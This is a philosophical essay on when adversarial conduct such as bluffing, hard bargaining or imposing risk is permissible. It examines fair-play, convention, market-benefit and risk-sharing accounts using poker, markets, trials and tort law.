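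Philosophers have mainly used the principle of fair play to explain why citizens should obey the law. It normally gives people a duty, such as paying the fare. Applbaum instead uses it to remove a duty, so that a player may do to another player what he ordinarily may not.

The step could go like this at a poker table. Each player loses money by putting up with the others' bluffs and gains from their putting up with his, since otherwise there would be no game. Suppose one of them plays happily all evening, then loses a large pot to a bluff and demands his money back because he was deceived. He is behaving like the man on the train. Fairness requires him to put up with the bluff, so he can't also have a claim that the others refrain from bluffing.

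The last part of this is open to question. Perhaps a player owes it to the others not to complain even though they have wronged him. In a similar dispute about states, William Edmundson argues that fair play can create duties but not the kind of power a government claims. Tosi replies that it can create that power too, because a scheme's rules also set how members repay what they receive. If that is right, the rules of poker can make exposure to bluffs the form of repayment, and a player who has to repay that way keeps no separate claim against being bluffed.

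### Poker, a used car and a trial

Applbaum gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the permission and asks which games in business, law and politics meet them. Because the permission derives from the ordinary obligation, Tosi's five conditions for that obligation are also a reasonable test of the permission. A practice that fails them presumably doesn't give anyone the permission Applbaum describes either.

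Poker easily meets these conditions. The players can state its rules, and the same rules apply to everybody. They join because they want the game, and each pays for it with the money he loses to bluffs. It doesn't matter that some play much better than others, because fair play in Tosi's sense concerns only the rules of the scheme. Two school basketball teams can play fair even if one comes from a rich district and the other from a poor one, but not if one team has to shoot at a smaller rim.

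Fair play also explains why the other players may bluff Paolo although he refused his consent. In a parallel case from Tosi, a man jumps over the turnstile at a railway station. He clearly does not agree to pay, but he owes the fare because he takes the ride. Likewise, the others may bluff Paolo because he takes a seat and a share of the pots. If the footballer with the sign on his shirt runs with the ball and only the others have to worry about tackles, he too is taking an advantage that the rules give nobody.

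Paolo could accept that he owes the others something and offer to pay an extra £20 each night if they agree not to bluff him. Jiafeng Zhu has raised this kind of objection to the principle in general, asking why a person who benefits must follow the rules, even if he has to give something back. Tosi answers that the members produce the benefit jointly, and the rules are the terms on which they offer it to others. Someone who takes the benefit and gives something else in return ignores those terms and imposes his own. The players are free to accept Paolo's £20, but he can't insist that they do.

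The view that rules give the permission is hard to apply to used-car sales, which may lack the relevant rules. The legal philosopher Morawetz distinguishes practices such as chess, in which people must know definite rules before they can take part, from practices with looser rules that change as people use them. Car dealing is at best the looser kind. For Tosi, a rule exists only where people treat a breach of it as grounds for blame. Card players would blame a man who wanted his stake back after a bluff, but hardly anyone would blame a customer who made a scene in the showroom after discovering that the dealer had lied about the gearbox. It is therefore doubtful that any rule requires customers to put up with such lies.

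Even if there were such a rule, the customer would not benefit from it. Poker players benefit from bluffing because the game would be different and duller without it, but the customer wants a car, and he could have bought the same one from an honest dealer. He also hasn't accepted anything on the dealer's terms if, like Carson's adolescent, he doesn't know them. And the dealer does most of the lying, because he knows the car and the customer doesn't.

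The argument works better for two dealers who meet every week at a trade auction and mislead each other about their lowest prices. Each both gains and loses from the custom, and neither could reasonably complain. Strudler defends lies of this kind, and fair play is one way to explain the fairness he requires before anyone can assume a risk. But the argument covers only the two dealers. If one of them also lies about a car's brakes, the lie could lead to injuries to the eventual owner's children or to pedestrians.

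A trial has rules that judges enforce, but whether it is reasonably fair depends on the trial. A court's rules direct each side to make its own case, so a litigant who can't afford to do so is closer to the team with the smaller rim. Without those rules, having a feeble lawyer might look more like the bad luck of the team from the poor district, which does not make the match unfair.

People in a courtroom differ in how far they have accepted its benefits. A company that sues a rival has chosen the courts and hopes to gain from them, so it can't fairly object when the rival's barrister makes a weak defence look as strong as possible. The rival gets some protection from the procedure, though it might have preferred never to need it. A truthful witness who was summoned loses a day's work and gains nothing from this trial. If the barrister makes her look like a liar, he can't justify it by saying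 that she takes the benefits of cross-examination while avoiding its burdens.

Michael Huemer would also ask whether humiliating her does any good. He thinks a person must follow only those rules of a scheme that help produce its benefit. In his example, a lifeboat is leaking and most of the passengers want Bob to decide what to do. Bob orders everyone to bail, pray to Poseidon, whip themselves with their belts and pay $50 to Sally, who helped him get chosen. Huemer thinks fairness requires only the bailing. Tosi disagrees. He argues that people who need each other's help often have to accept rules they think pointless, and that the boat might sink if nobody were bound by such compromises. He thinks it is enough that the rules as a whole produce the benefit.

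Tosi's answer is persuasive about prayers and small payments, but less so when the pointless rule allows one person to injure another, because the burden of compromise then falls mainly on whoever is in the way. Everyone in the lifeboat also stands to gain if it stays afloat. The passengers could agree to whip themselves, but their agreement would not entitle them to whip a fisherman in the next boat.

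### Benefits that people did not ask for

That fisherman might still benefit from the scheme, perhaps because the lifeboat carries a lamp that happens to light his nets. Robert Nozick discussed this kind of case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The residents of a neighbourhood set up a public-address system, and each spends a day playing records, reading the news and telling stories over it. One resident has enjoyed listening now and then, and eventually the others tell him it is his turn. Nozick thought the resident had no duty to give up the day. As Tosi summarises the objection, people could force unwanted benefits on others and then demand a contribution, which could exceed what the benefits were worth.

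If the objection succeeds, fair play exposes outsiders to harm as well as limiting what participants may do. Boxing promoters could play the commentary over loudspeakers for passers-by to enjoy, then tell them that they must accept the risk of being punched, as participants do.

The usual answer distinguishes accepting a benefit from merely receiving it. A. John Simmons, who defends the principle but denies that it explains why citizens must obey the state, relies on this distinction. Someone who goes to a well and draws water accepts a benefit, whereas someone who hears music through an open window only receives one. The man who hears the commentary may owe something on Hart's wording, but on Rawls's he does not, unless he has done more than hear it.

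Tosi keeps the acceptance condition but thinks acceptance depends on a person's attitude and requires no action. Someone accepts a benefit if he welcomes it, knows the rules that come with it and gains more from it than he would lose by obeying them, whether or not anyone could tell. Tosi also suspects that receiving a benefit is sometimes enough, though he does not defend this. So on his view the distinction between accepting and receiving gives a passer-by only weak protection, because a man who quietly likes the commentary may have accepted it.

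The other conditions matter more to Tosi's argument. In one version of the well example, some villagers agree at a meeting to dig and maintain a well, and later a woman who took no part draws water from it. Many philosophers would say she has failed to play fair, but Tosi disagrees because the villagers had no rule under which newcomers could join. She may owe them compensation for using their property, but she has no role in the scheme, so she cannot have failed to do her part.

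Rules give different people different parts, and this limits what each person has to bear. A spectator who buys a ticket has accepted a benefit, and the rules require her to pay, keep her seat and not throw things. They don't require her or the referee to accept being punched. The man on the pavement has no part under the rules. If he lingers to listen, he is like a passer-by who enjoys a street musician and walks on without paying. Ronald Dworkin says such a person may be selfish but has not broken any obligation.

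The promoters could not make him a legitimate target by announcing that anyone who lingers joins the bout as one. The burden on him would far outweigh the benefit, and the scheme would fail the requirement that it be just. Tosi compares this requirement with the limit on promises that applies to the contract killer. Partners in a robbery may owe each other their agreed shares, but that does not give them permission to rob the bank.

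Members of the scheme owe the obligations of fair play to each other. A defence lawyer may owe it to the prosecutor to observe the rules of evidence, and the prosecutor may have no complaint if the defence wins by observing them. But the person whom the freed client later attacks was not a party to that arrangement, and the lawyers' fairness to each other doesn't answer his complaint.

### Living by a society's rules

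Some philosophers count far more people as members. Benbaji and Statman (2019) argue in *War by Agreement* that people can give up moral claims just by living by their society's rules. They developed the theory to defend the view that soldiers on both sides of a war may kill one another, but they also apply it to ordinary life, and their best example is driving.

A driver faces a sudden danger that will kill her unless she swerves into the oncoming lane, where she will kill another driver. Most people think that she must not swerve. If the same thing happens in the Sahara, where there are no lanes, neither driver is more in the other's way, and Benbaji and Statman think that each may save herself. The only difference between the cases is a convention about which side of the road to drive on. They add that the wrong in the first case cannot just be breaking the law, because what the driver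 does by swerving is much closer to homicide than to a traffic offence. So it seems that a convention can change what people owe each other.

Benbaji and Statman hold that a convention gives permission only if it meets three conditions. It must benefit everyone it governs, judged by what each person could expect before knowing how things would turn out. It must be fair. They imagine slaves who promise to obey if their masters will stop beating them. Both sides gain, but the slaves owe nothing, because the bargain rests on a gross injustice. Lastly, most members of the community must actually follow the convention. When people habitually follow such a rule, they waive some of their claims in exchange for what they expect to gain.

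Boxers do this knowingly, but a driver or even a passenger does it by getting into a car, without thinking about it and perhaps without knowing the rules in detail. The fairness condition also deals with the case of the sixteenth-century courtiers, since a custom of torturing people can be well established without being fair to anyone.

This is a much looser idea of waiver than the consent account uses. According to Benbaji and Statman, belonging to a society and taking part in its practices supports a presumption that a person freely accepts its rules, so long as they are fair and beneficial. But the presumption seems to depend more on the quality of the rules than on anything the person has done. A man born into a country with good traffic laws has not chosen them by failing to emigrate. If they bind him anyway, it is probably because they are fair and useful to him, so calling this a waiver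 adds little.

The difference becomes serious in Benbaji and Statman's example of an executioner who has good reason to believe that his prisoner is innocent. They say the prisoner has no claim against the executioner that he refrain from the killing. In their view, an executioner who knows the prisoner is innocent ought to refuse, but he does not wrong the prisoner if he goes ahead. They apply this only where the state and its courts are basically decent, so it would not cover Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris whose career Applbaum examines. Sanson beheaded people for Louis XVI and then for each faction of the Revolution in turn.

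Even in a decent state, it is hard to believe. The prisoner may well have been better off, over his whole life, in a country with courts, but it doesn't follow that he gave up his claim not to be killed for something he didn't do. Unlike a boxer, who can retire between rounds, he could not leave the criminal justice system when it began to go against him. Applbaum's point about descriptions applies here too, since the executioner is both carrying out a sentence and killing an innocent man. It is hard to see why the prisoner should object only to the judge.

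So Benbaji and Statman can extend permissions to cover some drawn-in parties whom fair play leaves out, but only by attributing to them a waiver they may never have noticed making. Their account gives less support for a permission against the man on the pavement. He lives in a town where people box, but he doesn't follow the rules of boxing and expects to gain nothing from the match, so he meets neither the rule-following condition nor the benefit condition.

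Roads are different, because nearly everyone uses them. A villager who has never owned a car still keeps to the pavement and buys bread delivered by lorry, so Benbaji and Statman could plausibly count him among those who live by the rules of the road. They would have trouble saying the same of a farmer in the next country if the lorry spilled diesel into a river that carried it to his farm.

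## The view that the benefit to outsiders gives the permission

The farmer whose river carries the spilled diesel doesn't use the other country's roads, but he may well gain from them, because haulage firms that undercut one another make his tools and fertiliser cheaper. On the benefit account, gains like these to outsiders are what permit competitors to treat each other in ways that would ordinarily be wrong.

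Heath (2007) develops this idea for markets in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*. He takes many of his comparisons from sport.

### A problem left unsolved on purpose

Heath's first example is a subway passenger who is tempted to leave his newspaper on the seat when he gets off. If every passenger does this, they all ride in dirty cars. This is a collective action problem, in which each person does what suits him best and everyone ends up worse off than if they had all held back. In his two-passenger version, each gets a satisfaction of 2 if both take their papers away and 1 if both leave them. Heath thinks that much of everyday morality, including the rules against lying and theft, exists to prevent outcomes like the second.

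Competitions have the same structure, except that the organisers want the competitors to stay trapped in it. If a random group of people ran a race without notice, the most talented runner would generally win. If the organisers announce the race months ahead, less talented runners can improve their chances by training, so the talented ones have to train too. Once everyone trains three hours a day, somebody has a reason to train four, and the others must match it. The most talented runner still wins, but everyone has given up hours a day to train.

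The newspaper numbers also fit two runners, Ann and Ben. Suppose that if only one of them trains hard, that runner gets 3 and the other gets 0.

| | Ben trains lightly | Ben trains hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ann trains lightly | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann 0, Ben 3 |
| Ann trains hard | Ann 3, Ben 0 | Ann 1, Ben 1 |

Ann does better by training hard whether Ben trains lightly (3 instead of 2) or hard (1 instead of 0). The same is true for Ben, so both train hard and get 1 each, although both would prefer 2.

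The runners could agree to train less. Heath quotes Robert Frank and Philip Cook on the film *Chariots of Fire*, in which British college runners observe an unspoken limit on training until a runner from outside their group ignores it and wins. Audiences side with him. Heath explains this by arguing that a desirable competition has positive externalities, which are benefits to people who are not party to it. Spectators get a better race. If hard training leaves the two runners worse off by 2 in total but makes the race worth 5 more to spectators, the total benefit rises by 3.

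By Heath's test, a competition is healthy if its external benefits outweigh the competitors' losses, and unhealthy if they do not. Steroids work just as training does, because once one athlete takes them the others must follow or lose. But steroids fail the test because they damage an athlete's health in the long run, whereas training usually improves it. The 1994 attack on the skater Nancy Kerrigan fails more obviously. People around her rival Tonya Harding arranged to have Kerrigan struck on the knee, which improved Harding's chances and did nothing for anyone who wanted to see good skating.

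Competitors don't have to aim at the benefit to outsiders. Two petrol stations across the road from each other would both earn more if both kept their prices high. But each can win the other's customers by charging less, so they cut prices until neither has unsold petrol. Drivers gain, and everybody else can learn from the resulting price how scarce petrol is, a benefit Heath considers more important. The law deliberately keeps the owners in this predicament. In *The Corporation's Place in Society*, a review of Heath's later book, Rauterberg (2016) points out that managers who agree to charge the same price can go to prison. Heath adds that nobody wants a station owner to ask himself, before lowering his prices, how he would like it if the station across the street did that to him.

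The benefit account works well for the rival station owner, who is a problem for the consent account. He may have been selling petrol there for thirty years before the other station opened, and he never agreed to lose his customers.

The benefit account does worse with private games. Four friends who play poker in a kitchen benefit nobody outside it, but they may still bluff one another. Under Heath's test, we would also have to weigh a boxing crowd's excitement against the damage to the boxers' brains, and boxing might well fail. That could be a good reason for a country to ban the sport, but it is hardly a reason for a boxer to complain that his willing opponent's jab wronged him. So the benefit account can't explain every permission that participants have, though it may explain some that consent cannot.

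### When somebody else pays

Suppose that Ann and Ben train before dawn, with their coaches driving behind them and sounding their horns to set the pace. The horns wake a nurse who is sleeping after a late shift and has no interest in athletics. If the lost sleep makes her worse off by 4, the spectators still gain 5, but the runners lose 2 and she loses 4, so the total falls by 1. The contest now does more harm than good, and the reason for encouraging the runners to outdo each other no longer applies.

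If the lost sleep harms the nurse by only 2, the total is still positive by 1 and the contest passes, because a simple sum lets a benefit to some outsiders offset a harm to others. But the nurse has gained nothing, and it would be odd to answer her complaint by telling her how much the spectators enjoyed the race.

Heath also has a stricter test, which he applies to each strategy separately. He calls his theory of business ethics the market failures approach. A market failure is a case in which a market wastes resources, for instance because a seller can hide a defect or push a cost onto somebody outside the deal. His later book, which Rauterberg quotes, restricts firms to strategies "that would be permissible under conditions of perfect competition", meaning in an idealised market without such failures. In that market the runners would have to pay for the nurse's sleep. If a route through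 the park cost them 1 between them, they would take it rather than pay her 2, so they use her street only because she bears the cost.

The limit on harming outsiders follows from the reason for the permission:

1. Competitors may harm one another because their contest benefits other people.
2. The contest has this effect when they win by doing something better, such as making the same goods more cheaply.
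3. A firm that dumps its waste on its neighbours can charge less than its rivals without producing anything more cheaply. It has only moved part of the cost.
4. Its rivals then have to dump their waste too or lose their customers.
5. So the reason for the permission doesn't extend to dumping, and the neighbours keep whatever claims they had.

Economists call the process in step 4 a race to the bottom, and one took place in Hungary in 1994. Shortly after the government privatised food production, an epidemic of lead poisoning broke out because paprika makers were grinding up old paint, much of it lead-based, and adding it to the spice to improve its colour. Customers couldn't tell, so honest makers were at a disadvantage. The practice was so common that officials had to order all the paprika in the country off the shelves and destroy it.

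Some losses to outsiders come about through prices, and changing prices are how the market produces its benefits. If one petrol station drives the other out of business, the café next to the closed station loses its lunchtime trade. Heath thinks investors are entitled to take their money out of a failing factory whatever the social consequences, even if this ruins a town. Smoke, by contrast, reaches the neighbours by what he calls an "extra-market mechanism". Like the manufacturer who loses a sale to Zach, the café owner probably had no claim to the trade, whereas people do have a claim against being poisoned.

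Zach does badly on this test, because Heath allows hard bargaining and aggressive pricing but not deception. When Zach told Abe that other customers were very interested, he was pretending that there was competition for the machine. If other buyers had really been competing for it, he could have told the truth and let them push up the price.

Heath asks whether an advertisement works by exploiting the customer's ignorance, not whether it meets everyday standards of honesty. By those standards, he says, almost all advertising is false, and he doesn't think this matters in itself. He considers it unethical to label food "now fat free" if it never contained fat, even though the label is literally true and legal.

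He adds that firms must not cheat, exploit loopholes, or copy a rival who does either. In a footnote he mentions the Enron traders who exploited the rules of California's electricity market. Enron's lawyers reviewed one of the traders' strategies after it may have contributed to a state power emergency, and found no problem "other than a public-relations risk". The Californians facing the emergency had no part in Enron's trades.

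### Would the nurse be satisfied?

How well this limit protects outsiders depends on what Heath means by efficiency. He describes his view as Paretian. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Rauterberg objects that almost nothing passes this test, since even a law against fraud makes con artists worse off. He thinks it is more accurate to read Heath as using the Kaldor-Hicks standard, under which a change is efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do.

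The difference matters to the nurse. Suppose that the park is far away and running there would cost the runners 3, while using her street costs her 2, so the street is the efficient route. With their gain of 5, the spectators could pay the runners 2 and the nurse 2 and still be 1 ahead. On the Pareto standard, somebody must pay her. On the Kaldor-Hicks standard, it is enough that somebody could, so she can lose sleep and get nothing in return. Heath's wording supports paying her, because he objects to an "uncompensated displacement of costs". But Rauterberg's summary of the view is that firms should not pollute "beyond what is socially desirable", which permits some pollution whether or not anyone pays the neighbours.

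As a contractualist, Applbaum would not accept the sum, because the spectators' enjoyment gives the nurse no reason to put up with the noise. He also insists that a good system does not make every act within it permissible. Competition between grocers is good for a town, but that doesn't justify everything a grocer does to get ahead. According to Heath, Applbaum thinks that much adversarial behaviour wrongs the other competitors and may be permissible only because the contest as a whole does enough good to outweigh the wrong. Heath thinks this is broadly right, though he admits that it means using the competitors for other people's benefit.

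Heath's test for strategies is a partial reply to Applbaum, since it rules out strategies that contribute nothing to the system's benefit. But it still allows a generally useful kind of act when a particular instance does no good. For example, a supermarket might cut its prices until the only shop in a village closes, then shut its own branch a year later. Heath could say that a market can't work if firms have to justify each price cut separately. That is plausible, but it doesn't help a villager who now has to travel twenty miles for milk.

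Another worry is that Heath explains the wrong by the loss to society rather than the harm to the victims. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* quotes him as saying that profiting from market failure is objectionable because it "undermines the social benefits" that justify seeking profit. The people who ate the paprika would say that selling it was objectionable because it poisoned them. Their claim not to be poisoned is older than the market and doesn't depend on a theory of competition. Heath's theory is more convincing as an account of where the competitors' permission stops.

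The reviewer raises two more objections. The first is that Heath says he avoids contested moral values but seems to rely on the greatest good of the greatest number without admitting it. The nurse's case suggests that this is a fair complaint about the Kaldor-Hicks version. The second is that positive externalities also count as market failures, so Heath would apparently have to condemn a business for benefiting strangers. This seems less fair, because the review lists a duty to minimise negative externalities, and a firm whose flower beds please the neighbours is not profiting at their expense.

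### "If I don't, someone else will"

A company that dumps its waste may say that if it stopped, a rival would take its customers and dump just as much. Competition often makes this true. Heath notes that a surgeon who performs unnecessary operations puts no pressure on other surgeons to do the same, while an athlete who takes steroids puts every rival at a disadvantage.

Applbaum thinks the argument justifies little. A contract killer can usually say that his client would have hired somebody else, and Sanson could have said that Paris would find another executioner. If the argument worked, every paprika maker could have used it, and the people with lead poisoning would have had nobody to complain to, even though somebody made each jar.

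The premise is also often only partly true. A rival that takes over the customers may have to expand and charge more, so it will probably sell less and dump less. But if a fairly clean firm closes, its customers may go to a dirtier one, and the neighbours will breathe more smoke. This gives the clean firm a reason to stay in business, but not to pollute as much as its rival.

Heath treats competitive pressure as an excuse and never as a justification. A justified act isn't wrong, while an excused act is wrong but the person who did it is less to blame. A paprika maker who would have gone bankrupt without the paint may deserve some sympathy, but the people he poisoned can still demand that he stop and pay for the harm.

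### Experiments on people who trade at others' expense

The benefit account depends on competitors leaving outsiders alone when the rules don't force them to. Economists have studied in the laboratory how far competitors do this.

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) studied whether trading changes how much people value avoiding harm to a third party, in this case a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed. In one version, a participant watched a video of mice dying from gas and then chose between €10 and a mouse's life. In another, a buyer and a seller bargained for ten rounds over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. Of the people who decided alone, 46 per cent took the €10, while 72 per cent of sellers accepted €10 or less at least once. In a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, described in the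 Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*, the figure was 76 per cent. Falk and Szech concluded that market interaction tends to lower moral values.

In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2013) replied almost at once that the results should be read in the opposite way. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) raised a more specific objection. The people who decided alone had chosen once, whereas the traders had ten chances to accept a low price, and one acceptance was enough to count. The difference could therefore come entirely from the repetition.

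To separate the two, they ran four versions of a similar experiment in Zurich. Participants could either share 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters give 60 francs to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In the market versions, two people bargained over the 20 francs for three minutes. In the others, one person decided alone which divisions of the money to accept while a partner waited. Some participants did this once and others ten times. The table shows the share who were willing, at least once, to take 10 francs or less and leave the patient without the operation.

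| | Once | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Bartling and colleagues reproduced the first result when they repeated the original comparison between one person choosing once and two people bargaining ten times. But among people who chose only once, the market made almost no difference, and the gap between the two ten-round groups was small enough to be due to chance. Repetition raised the figure in both settings. About 40 per cent of those who decided alone for ten rounds never changed their price, and they behaved like the people who chose once. Of the other 57, 51 accepted 10 francs or less in their least generous round, but only 24 did so in their most generous one.

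This isn't very reassuring, because most people knew that taking the money looked bad. When the researchers asked a separate group of 62 how most of the others would rate it, 61 expected them to call it inappropriate. Even so, 56 per cent of those who bargained once were willing to accept some share of the 20 francs, and 85 per cent of those who bargained ten times were willing at least once. The experiment suggests that many of them would have done the same without a market, not that markets made them worse. The researchers also say they haven't ruled out that markets sometimes erode moral values.

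An experiment that looks more like an ordinary market gives more encouraging evidence. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) let firms choose between a cheap production method that harmed third parties and a more expensive one that reduced the harm. In Switzerland, many firms and consumers persistently preferred the less harmful product, and buyers paid extra for it. An entry of the same title in FORRT's register of replications lists one successful replication in 2019, with Bartling again among the researchers. Spreading the harm over many people only slightly changed how much participants cared about it, which matters because pollution usually harms many people a little.

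Two of the same economists, Bartling and Özdemir, tested the argument that someone else will do it anyway. An early version of their study, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reported that people didn't use the argument where a social norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to act selfishly where there was no norm and somebody else would have stepped in. In the published version (2023), they say more cautiously that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the effect. If they are right, the argument may do the most damage where a harm is so new that people haven't yet decided what they think of it.

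*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) pooled 45 experimental designs from different research teams. Results varied between designs by much more than chance would explain, so no single experiment, whether about mice or leprosy, should carry much weight. One of the teams wrote in The Conversation (2023) that competition had little effect on morality on average. In its own experiment, only the people who lost a number-guessing contest became more dishonest, by about a third of a standard deviation. The team had not set out to test this and nobody has yet repeated the result, but it suggests watching the firms that are falling behind.

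### What it takes for restraint to survive

In the Zurich bargaining experiment, one person who refused every division could save the patient's operation. In a competitive market, by contrast, one willing seller may often be able to supply everybody. Suppose that each firm has a 56 per cent chance of being willing to harm outsiders for profit, the share in the single-round market. If five firms decide independently, the chance that at least one is willing is about 98 per cent. The number is only an illustration, since the experiment's subjects were Swiss students, not firms. But restraint that is common among competitors may still protect outsiders very little.

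Rauterberg's main criticism of Heath is that competition removes those who show restraint. A firm that gives up profitable but harmful strategies has higher costs than its rivals and loses customers until it closes. If its managers persist, the shareholders can replace them. The firm's shares are also worth less than they would be under less scrupulous managers, so somebody can make money by buying it and reversing the policy. He asks readers to imagine that ExxonMobil decided to pay $85 a ton for the damage from its carbon emissions. He expects that its share price would plummet and that existing or new shareholders would soon fire the managers.

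Heath concedes that competitive pressure would probably stop any corporation from following all his rules in the near term, and he offers them as an ideal. According to Rauterberg, he also suggests that managers in the same industry could come to trust one another and agree not to exploit a market failure. Rauterberg answers that such agreements would break down for the same reason price-fixing agreements do, since every member can gain by leaving, and less scrupulous firms can enter the industry. Rauterberg allows that doctors manage to follow ethical rules that cost them money. But Heath's own remark about surgeons shows why doctors are a poor model here, because an honest surgeon doesn't lose patients to a dishonest one the way an honest paprika maker loses customers.

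Sport bans steroids and tests for them rather than relying on athletes to avoid them for the good of the sport. A law against dumping works similarly, since it lets a careful firm stay in business by imposing the same cost on its rivals. Such a law will never cover everything, so Heath also wants managers to respect the purpose of the rules.

He also thinks that firms must not oppose rules meant to correct a market failure. The petroleum industry fought the ban on leaded petrol, and American car makers lobbied against mandatory seat belts and catalytic converters. Heath calls this doubly unethical, because these firms first exploited the failure and then spent money to keep it in place. They also had much less excuse for opposing the rules than for exploiting the failure, since a refiner that stops adding lead on its own may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a ban applies to both.

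## The view that outsiders may be put at risk without their consent

The ban on leaded petrol removed lead from exhaust fumes, but driving continues, and cars still kill people who have never driven and never agreed to the risk. If imposing a risk required consent in the way that punching someone does, any one person put at risk by cars could forbid everyone else to drive.

### A veto for everyone

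Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes what would follow if people could forbid any action that put them at risk without their consent. A resident could forbid anybody to drive in his town. The drivers could forbid him to heat his house with coal, because the smoke slightly raises their chances of falling ill. Everyone could block everyone else, and the result would be a "society of stalemates".

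Getting everyone's agreement in advance is hopeless in a large population. If a city of a million people needed a unanimous vote to run buses, and each resident independently had a one in 100,000 chance of voting no, the chance of a unanimous yes would be about one in 22,000.

The consent account faces a serious difficulty that philosophers call the paralysis problem. On that account, boxers may not punch a man on the pavement because he has never waived his claim against being punched. But if he also has a claim against even the slightest chance that a boxer will fall on him, he presumably has one against the slightest chance that a roofer will drop a tile on him, and then nobody may mend a roof that overlooks a street.

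Robert Nozick raised the problem in 1974, although his own political theory rests on individual rights. He saw no principled way to justify the obvious solution, a threshold below which a risk is too small to violate a right. In his tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Since that tradition sets no minimum size for harms, he did not see how it could set a minimum probability.

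Another solution is to let people infringe the right as long as they compensate everyone they put at risk. Every driver would then owe a tiny sum to each person he passed, and most of those people would owe him the same when they drove past him. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with both solutions and concludes that the objection seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can say where the threshold lies.

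Giving up the right not to be put at risk without consent altogether would be worse. Fried's *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012) discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of playing Russian roulette on somebody who doesn't know about it. The gun has one bullet in six chambers and doesn't go off. Thomson thought it wasn't obvious that she had infringed any right. Fried finds this kind of view perplexing, since such an act is surely wrong because it could have killed someone. In her opinion, putting a person at risk and harming a person are the same conduct, seen before and after the result is known.

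Something must distinguish the roulette player from the roofer. It can't be consent, because neither of them asked for it.

### Risks that people impose on one another

The people in the street also put the roofer in some danger, for instance when they drive past his ladder. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) argued that much of accident law depends on comparing the risks that each side imposes on the other. Risks are reciprocal when people expose one another to roughly the same amount of danger. Two aircraft flying in the same area impose reciprocal risks of collision, but the risk a pilot imposes on homeowners under his flight path is not reciprocal, since they do nothing that endangers planes.

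The law Fletcher describes follows this pattern. After a mid-air collision, a pilot is liable only if he was negligent, but if a plane crashes onto a house, the plane's owner has to pay however carefully the pilot flew. Someone who keeps a wild animal must pay for any harm it does. The owner of an ordinary pet usually doesn't have to, because most people have pets, children or friends who are a slight danger to the neighbours, and these risks cancel out.

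The idea behind the test is that everybody has a right to "the maximum amount of security compatible with a like security for everyone else". People have to put up with the background risks that they all create, and anyone injured by an additional risk can claim damages from whoever created it.

However, this doesn't mean that the person put at risk can stop someone else from creating the risk. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a captain kept his ship tied to somebody else's dock during a two-day storm because putting to sea would have been foolhardy. The ship battered the dock and did $500 of damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that staying was reasonable but still made the ship's owner pay. Fletcher thinks society often needs to distribute risk unequally, and he treats compensation as a substitute for the security the victim has lost.

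Fried complains that writers on accident law often confuse whether an activity should go ahead with who should pay if it goes wrong. Fletcher separates the two questions, but his test mainly answers the second. It doesn't explain why the captain was allowed to use the dock, or why a man may not fire a cannon down the high street even if he compensates the families of those he kills.

A rival approach, which Fletcher calls the paradigm of reasonableness, answers both questions by weighing the possible harms of a risk against its benefits. He treats *Brown v. Kendall* (1850) as the pivotal case. Kendall was beating two fighting dogs with a stick to separate them when he raised the stick and hit Brown, a bystander, in the eye. The chief justice of Massachusetts held that Brown had to prove that Kendall had failed to take ordinary care. If separating the dogs was worthwhile and Kendall did it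 sensibly, Brown gets no compensation for a serious eye injury. Fletcher objects that the usefulness of a risk has no bearing on whether its victim has a right to recover.

His own test depends on whose risks we compare. Motorists form a community whose members have to put up with one another's ordinary driving, but a villager who has never owned a car doesn't belong to it. The villager puts drivers in almost no danger, so it seems that a driver who hits him should compensate him even if she drove perfectly.

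Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity. He argues that how far each side could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity both override it. The villager's case seems to support this view. A lorry bringing the villager's bread and a sports car a stranger is driving for fun may endanger him equally, and he endangers neither, but he has more reason to complain about the sports car. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, also thinks that fairness in accident law is largely about how people share the burdens and benefits of risky activities.

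### A system that works for the person at risk

For Hansson, whether people may be put at risk depends partly on who benefits. He criticises the usual method of risk analysis, which multiplies each harm by its probability and adds up the results for everyone. He imagines a polluting industry in Sweden whose economic advantages to the country outweigh the total risk to health. The people who live near the plant bear all of that risk but get a much smaller share of the advantages. The standard calculation leaves this out because it counts a benefit to one person as making up for a danger to another.

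Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right is overridden when the risk is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed to it.

This deals with much of the paralysis problem. The villager gains nothing when a particular stranger drives past on her way to the beach, but he is better off in a country where people may drive than in one where they may not. The arrangement as a whole has to be good for him, but nobody has to ask him about each car. Benbaji and Statman's conditions for a convention are similar, but Hansson doesn't need to claim that the villager has waived anything.

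The difficulty is deciding how large a system to consider. The polluting firm could say that its chimney is part of an industrial country whose hospitals and railways benefit its neighbours. Almost everybody is better off than they would be with no industry, so this argument would justify nearly any chimney. But if we judge every activity separately, we give outsiders something like the veto again.

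The requirement that the system be equitable helps here. The neighbours could still have the hospitals and railways if the firm fitted a filter or paid them for living with the smoke. An arrangement that puts the danger on them when a fairer one is available isn't equitable, even if it leaves them better off than their great-grandparents.

### Before the harm and after it

Contractualists such as Applbaum ask whether each person affected has reason to accept a principle. When the principle creates risks, they have to decide whether to consider people's positions before the outcome, when nobody knows who will suffer (the ex ante view), or afterwards, when somebody has (the ex post view).

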